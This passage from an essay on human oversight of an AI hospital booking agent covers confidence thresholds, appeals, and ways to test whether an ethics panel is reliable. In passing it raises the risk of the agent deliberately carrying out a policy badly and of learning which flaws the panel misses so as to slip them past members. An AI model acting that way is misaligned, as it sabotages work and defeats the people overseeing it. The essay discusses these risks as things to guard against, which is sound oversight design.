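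### How sure the agent should be

The same losses determine how sure the hospital should be before it acts. Let p be the chance that the policy is acceptable. Acting has an expected loss of 9 × (1 − p), and waiting has an expected loss of p. The two are equal when p is 0.9, so the hospital should act only when it is more than 90% sure that the policy is acceptable.

With the agent and panel in the example, the threshold leads to the same decisions as the asymmetric rule. If both approve, the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97%, and the policy can go ahead. If only the agent approves, the probability is 69%, and if only the panel approves, it is 31%. Both are well below the 90% threshold.

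An agent would have to start out very confident to stay above 90% after the panel refused. The next table gives the starting confidence it would need.

| How often the panel is right | Confidence needed before hearing its refusal |
|---|---|
| 60% | 93.1% |
| 70% | 95.5% |
| 80% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

The five models in the medical ethics test couldn't have been accurate enough, on average, to justify that confidence. Even if the majority had been right in all 59 cases, the models disagreed often enough that their average accuracy would have been only 88%. Llama lowers that average, and newer models may be better, but the test doesn't show that any model is right 97% of the time.

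The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of nine. A ratio of two gives a threshold of 67%, and a ratio of 19 gives 95%. As with the voting rule, somebody other than the agent should set the ratio in advance, because a low one would let the agent act more often.

### Trials, appeals and the cost of waiting

A reversible trial can sometimes break a deadlock by reducing the harm a mistake would do. Suppose the booking policy ran in one clinic for three months, with a promise to end it if absences rose. If this cut the harm of wrongly acting from nine to 1.5, while the harm of wrongly refusing stayed at one, the threshold would fall to 60%. The agent's 69% would then be enough to recommend a trial, although the panel would still have to agree to it.

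Some effects of a trial can't be reversed. The clinic can restore a patient's old appointment slots but can't undo a late cancer diagnosis, so the trial should leave out urgent referrals. A trial of adult mode would have had a similar problem, since ending it wouldn't have ended a user's emotional attachment. The panel may have good reasons to refuse even a small trial, as Axon's board did.

If the panel refuses the trial too, the agent needs a way to appeal. It could reply once, in writing, to the panel's objections. If the panel still refused, the hospital's governance committee would read both documents and decide, and the agent would have to accept the decision. The agent should also be able to appeal when the panel approves something the agent judges harmful. It should then decline openly and explain why, rather than carry out the policy badly on purpose.

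AI companies have begun to write such procedures for other kinds of outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes the company's arrangements with four organisations that examine its models and safeguards on site. The arrangements include provisions for resolving disputes and publishing findings.

The hospital should publish its reasons whenever it overrules the panel. The notice should quote the panel's objection and explain whether the hospital disputes a fact or weighs the burden differently. It should also state what result would make the hospital stop and the date it will check for that result. A statement such as "We value the panel's input" would not meet any of these requirements. Companies can explain their decisions when they choose to. In September 2026, OpenAI publicly held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and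 admitted that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Waiting also does harm. If the booking policy would save ten popular slots a week, a delay of 13 weeks would waste 130 appointments that other patients could have used. The panel should see that figure before it refuses. But the side that wants to go ahead usually supplies the estimate. For example, Axon claimed that police might have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed, and didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The outside statistician should therefore check the agent's estimate of the harm from delay as carefully as its predictions about absences.

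A deadline would keep the panel from delaying a policy by not answering. If the panel hasn't replied after 30 days, the case should go to the governance committee. Silence shouldn't count as approval, because the agent could then get approval by sending the panel more documents than nine people can read in a month.

Some decisions can't wait even a day. If a burst pipe closes the eye clinic overnight, the agent has to move 200 appointments before morning. The hospital should have an emergency rule for this, such as putting the most urgent patients first and asking the duty manager about doubtful cases. The panel can review the rule beforehand and, the week after an emergency, check how the agent applied it.

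## Testing whether a panel works

The calculations about the hospital's panel used an assumed accuracy of 70% or 80%. Nobody knows the real figure for any ethics panel. GAO found in January 2023 that American regulators had never assessed how well the boards they oversee protect people.

### What regulators and boards measure

The FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the federal health department, oversee American boards. Their inspectors mostly check things that are easy to count, such as whether enough members attended a meeting, so a board could pass an inspection and still approve dangerous studies. OHRP inspected only about seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021.

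According to GAO, the main reason is that nobody has a validated measure of how well a board protects people. A board is also only one of several safeguards, so if a trial harms nobody, the reason may be the board, a careful researcher or luck. AEREO's *The Problem*, from a consortium that studies ethics boards, adds that it is much harder to tell whether a board has prevented harm than to document harm that occurred. Regulators once considered a central database of medical problems among participants, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many people questioned whether the numbers would be valid.

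Institutional review boards (IRBs) are also hard to evaluate. According to Fernandez Lynch (2024), they are usually measured on turnaround time, compliance, researchers' satisfaction and feedback about members. Participants' experiences are rarely measured. Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission but Difficult to Measure* reports that when her research group asked board directors what makes a good board, the directors didn't mention protecting participants.

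GAO recommended that the health department bring people together to find better measures, and suggested reviewing mock protocols, having members of other boards audit meetings, and conducting surveys. The department passed the question to its advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP. In October, SACHRP (2023) recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It also asked for new tools and for research grants to find out what to measure.

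Evidence for one of these proxies, accreditation by an outside body, is thin. In a 2021 survey of 253 administrators at accredited organisations, only 103 replied, and 73% of those said accreditation strengthened the protection of participants. They were also judging a process their own organisations had chosen to go through.

SACHRP's most interesting idea was to ask whether a board is reasonable. If a critic thinks a decision is wrong but can still see the board's point of view, the board was probably being reasonable. This test suits moral questions better than an answer key does, though SACHRP admits that reasonableness would be very hard to measure.

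Little has happened since. The survey figures come from OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), which reports on a webinar that covered four approaches: checking studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' discussions. The webinar did not cover mock protocols, the most direct test GAO had suggested. The health department (HHS) called the webinar the "culmination" of its efforts to convene interested parties, and it ended SACHRP on 31 March 2025. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that OHRP shrank to about 10 staff that spring, compared with about 40 at full staffing. GAO lists its recommendation as only partially addressed, and its latest update on the department's progress is from June 2024.

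### Six tests for the hospital's panel

The hospital therefore has no proven test to adopt. It can combine several imperfect ones, though nobody has tried them on a panel that advises an AI.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same case to two panels | Whether the verdict depends on who the members are | Which panel is right |
| Return an old case to the same panel | Whether the panel agrees with itself | Whether it was right either time |
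| Reorder or reword the case file | Whether presentation changes the verdict | Which version is fairer |
| Slip in seeded cases, which have a known flaw | Whether the panel catches flaws of that kind | Whether it would catch a flaw nobody had thought of |
| Compare the advice with later outcomes | Whether members predicted the effects well | Whether the verdict was fair |
| Trace the influence of lay and affected members | Whether they ever change a result | Whether the change was an improvement |

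The hospital learns more from sending a case to two panels if it also asks each panel to judge some of its own old cases again. Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University, who studied three American boards, told the webinar that boards follow their own "local precedents". Two boards can therefore disagree even when each follows its own past decisions. If the hospital's panel repeats its own verdicts much more often than it matches the other panel's, the two panels probably have lasting differences. If it repeats its own verdicts no more often than it matches the other panel's, the disagreements may come from chance, such as who was tired or who spoke first.

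The panel should wait at least six months before seeing a case again, and the tester should change details that don't matter, such as the clinic's name, so that members are less likely to recognise it. A different verdict isn't necessarily a fault, because the panel may have learned in the meantime that reminders work. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* calls inappropriate consistency just as troubling as arbitrary inconsistency. The tester should therefore ask why the verdict changed before counting it against the panel.

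Both tests need a lot of cases. If two panels agree on 15 cases out of 20, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

Rewording is harder to test, because a member who has read one version of a case can't come to the other version fresh. The tester could randomly give about half the members a file that opens with the popular slots the policy would save, and the rest a file that opens with the patients who would wait longer. Members would give their first answers privately, then see both versions before the meeting. With nine members and 20 cases, each version would get about 90 answers, so a gap in approval of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

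Later outcomes can be a misleading test of a panel. Luke Gelinas, who chairs ethics boards at Advarra, pointed out at the webinar that participants may come to harm after an excellent review and escape it after a terrible one. He would instead ask whether what the board knew at the time justified its conclusion. The hospital should judge its panel's verdicts the same way, and use outcomes only to score predictions, such as the nurse's estimate of extra absences. It will also see outcomes only for policies that went ahead, so if the panel refuses a good policy, nobody will find out how many patients it would have helped.

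The tester can trace the lay and affected members' influence by recounting each vote without them and checking whether other members moved towards their views between the private first answers and the final ones. Votes don't show all of this influence. If the relative's warning about 8 a.m. appointments leads the hospital to offer later ones to patients with carers, the relative has changed the policy without changing the verdict. A patient who changes nothing in two years may agree with the other members, or they may be ignoring her. The tester should ask her privately whether she feels heard, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests boards do with their members.

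### How many seeded cases are enough

Seeded cases come closest to measuring the hospital's main concern, how often the panel approves something it shouldn't. People should be able to agree that the planted flaw is a flaw without settling a moral dispute. For example, the summary of a booking policy might say that it excludes urgent referrals, while a table at the back includes them. Some flaws should be hard to find, because catching an obvious one shows only minimal competence.

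Suppose the panel sees 30 seeded cases and wrongly approves none. A panel that wrongly approved 10% of such cases would have a 0.9³⁰, or 4%, chance of doing this well. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%. But a panel that wrongly approved 5% would make no wrong approvals in 30 cases 21% of the time, so the test can't rule out that rate. Ruling it out would take 59 cases with no wrong approvals, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

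The table assumes that the panel meets monthly and gets one seeded case at each meeting.

| Seeded cases with no wrongful approval | True rate is probably below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | 4.9 years |
| 299 | 1% | 24.9 years |

If the panel wrongly approves even one case, the hospital would need 93 cases to get below 5%, which would take nearly eight years. Members who serve a single term of two or three years will have left long before then, so the result won't apply to the panel serving at the time.

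Testing a monthly panel with one flawed case per meeting can't prove that the panel is very reliable, but it can quickly show that the panel is bad. A panel that approves half of all flawed cases has only a 3% chance of rejecting five in a row, so five months of testing would probably expose it.

Several hospitals could get results faster by sharing a set of seeded cases. Ten panels would review 60 cases in six months, and if none made a mistake, that would be enough to put their average error rate below 5%. But for any one panel, six cases without a mistake would only rule out error rates above about 39%.

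These figures hold only for flaws like the ones in the test. Thirty cases with a misleading table don't show whether the panel would notice a policy that is unfair to carers. The tester also has to include some sound cases, because a panel that refused everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones. A refusal should count as a catch only if the panel found the flaw, since it might have refused for another reason.

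### Warning signs

The hospital can also watch for signs of trouble in the panel's ordinary work. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so the hospital should ask about it before accusing anyone.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel approves nearly everything | Members have stopped looking for problems | The agent has learned to send better proposals | Results on seeded cases |
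| Votes are nearly always unanimous | Members copy one another or think alike | The cases are easy | Private first answers |
| The panel agrees with the developer more each year | The developer has captured the panel | The developer has learned from the panel | Old cases that the panel refused |
| Members resign | The developer ignores or pressures them | They have moved house or are short of time | Interviews by an outsider |
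| The developer withdraws cases before a vote | It expects a refusal and plans to try another panel | It found a mistake in its own proposal | What happened to the plan afterwards |

Even if each of the nine members independently had a 95% chance of approving a case, all nine would approve it only 63% of the time, so a long run of 9–0 votes suggests that something is making them vote alike. If their private first answers were divided but their final votes weren't, the meeting probably produced the agreement, through either good arguments or pressure.

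Rising agreement with the developer is the hardest sign to interpret, because agreement can rise whether the panel is working or has been captured. Having the panel review an old case again can help distinguish the two. If the panel now approves a policy it refused two years ago, and neither the policy nor the facts have changed, its standards have. If it refuses again, agreement has probably risen because the developer's proposals have improved.

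A lack of warning signs isn't proof of health either. Nobody resigns from a panel that never objects to anything.

### Deceiving the members

Seeded cases require the tester to mislead people who are trying to help. A patient on the panel might spend an evening on a case, describe a painful experience to the other members, and then learn that the policy was invented. She could reasonably feel used. Stark told the webinar that trust between researchers and board members helps make a board effective, and secret tests could damage similar trust between a panel and its hospital.

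The tester can remove most of the deception by telling members when they join that some cases will be tests, without saying which. The members of the three English committees that reviewed dummy applications had agreed to something similar. The tester should reveal each test case straight after the vote, out of respect for the members and so that nobody acts on the verdict. Members should get their usual pay for reviewing test cases.

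The tests would still take members' time away from real cases. If nine members each spend three hours on a case, 59 seeded cases will take almost 1,600 hours. Members may also mistake a strange but real proposal for a test and take it less seriously. I think one seeded case a month is acceptable for a panel whose mistakes could hurt thousands of patients, but a panel that advises on the wording of letters probably doesn't need any.

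### Aiming at the measure

A panel that knows how the hospital scores it may start working to raise its score. SACHRP compares this to schools that "teach to the standard" and neglect everything else. If the hospital counts wrongful approvals, the panel's safest course is to refuse more often. If it counts agreement with another panel, members may try to guess the usual answer and keep an unusual worry to themselves.

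A real improvement in one measure can bring less benefit than expected. Staff at Penn State University's ethics review office shortened their own part of the review, but then found that researchers were taking longer over theirs. AEREO's *Recommendations* warns boards against an "audit culture" that pursues numbers for their own sake.

The hospital can reduce the problem by changing the kinds of flaw each year, scoring wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals, and never tying members' pay or reappointment to the results. It also helps if an outsider reads a few of the panel's decisions in full. A decision passes SACHRP's test of reasonableness if an outsider who disagrees with it can still follow the reasoning, and it is difficult for a panel to prepare for that test except by reasoning well.

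### Who should run the tests

The hospital and the agent's developer shouldn't run the tests, because either could use a poor result as an excuse to get rid of an awkward panel. The booking agent shouldn't have access to the seeded cases, because it could learn which flaws the panel tends to miss and use that to get them past the members. The patients' organisation chose the members, so it has a reason to want them to do well.

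Members of other hospitals' panels could do much of the testing. In CARE-Q, the network that the University of California and Stanford set up, staff from one university's ethics boards already review another's. They read its procedures, interview members and researchers, and watch meetings. This is cheap, and the reviewers bring good ideas back to their own boards. But reviewers may go easy on colleagues because they will one day be reviewed themselves, and CARE-Q's representative at the webinar acknowledged that a visit shows only how a board is working at that time.

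A university research group with no ties to the hospital would be a better choice to write the seeded cases and analyse the results, since both take some skill. It should give the patients' organisation a sealed description of each flaw before the panel votes, so that nobody can change what counts as a mistake afterwards. The fund that pays the panel could also pay the group. Each year the group should publish the number of seeded cases, the number the panel missed and the range of error rates consistent with those results, without naming individual members. If the results are poor, the patients' organisation should decide whether the panel needs training, more time per case or new members.
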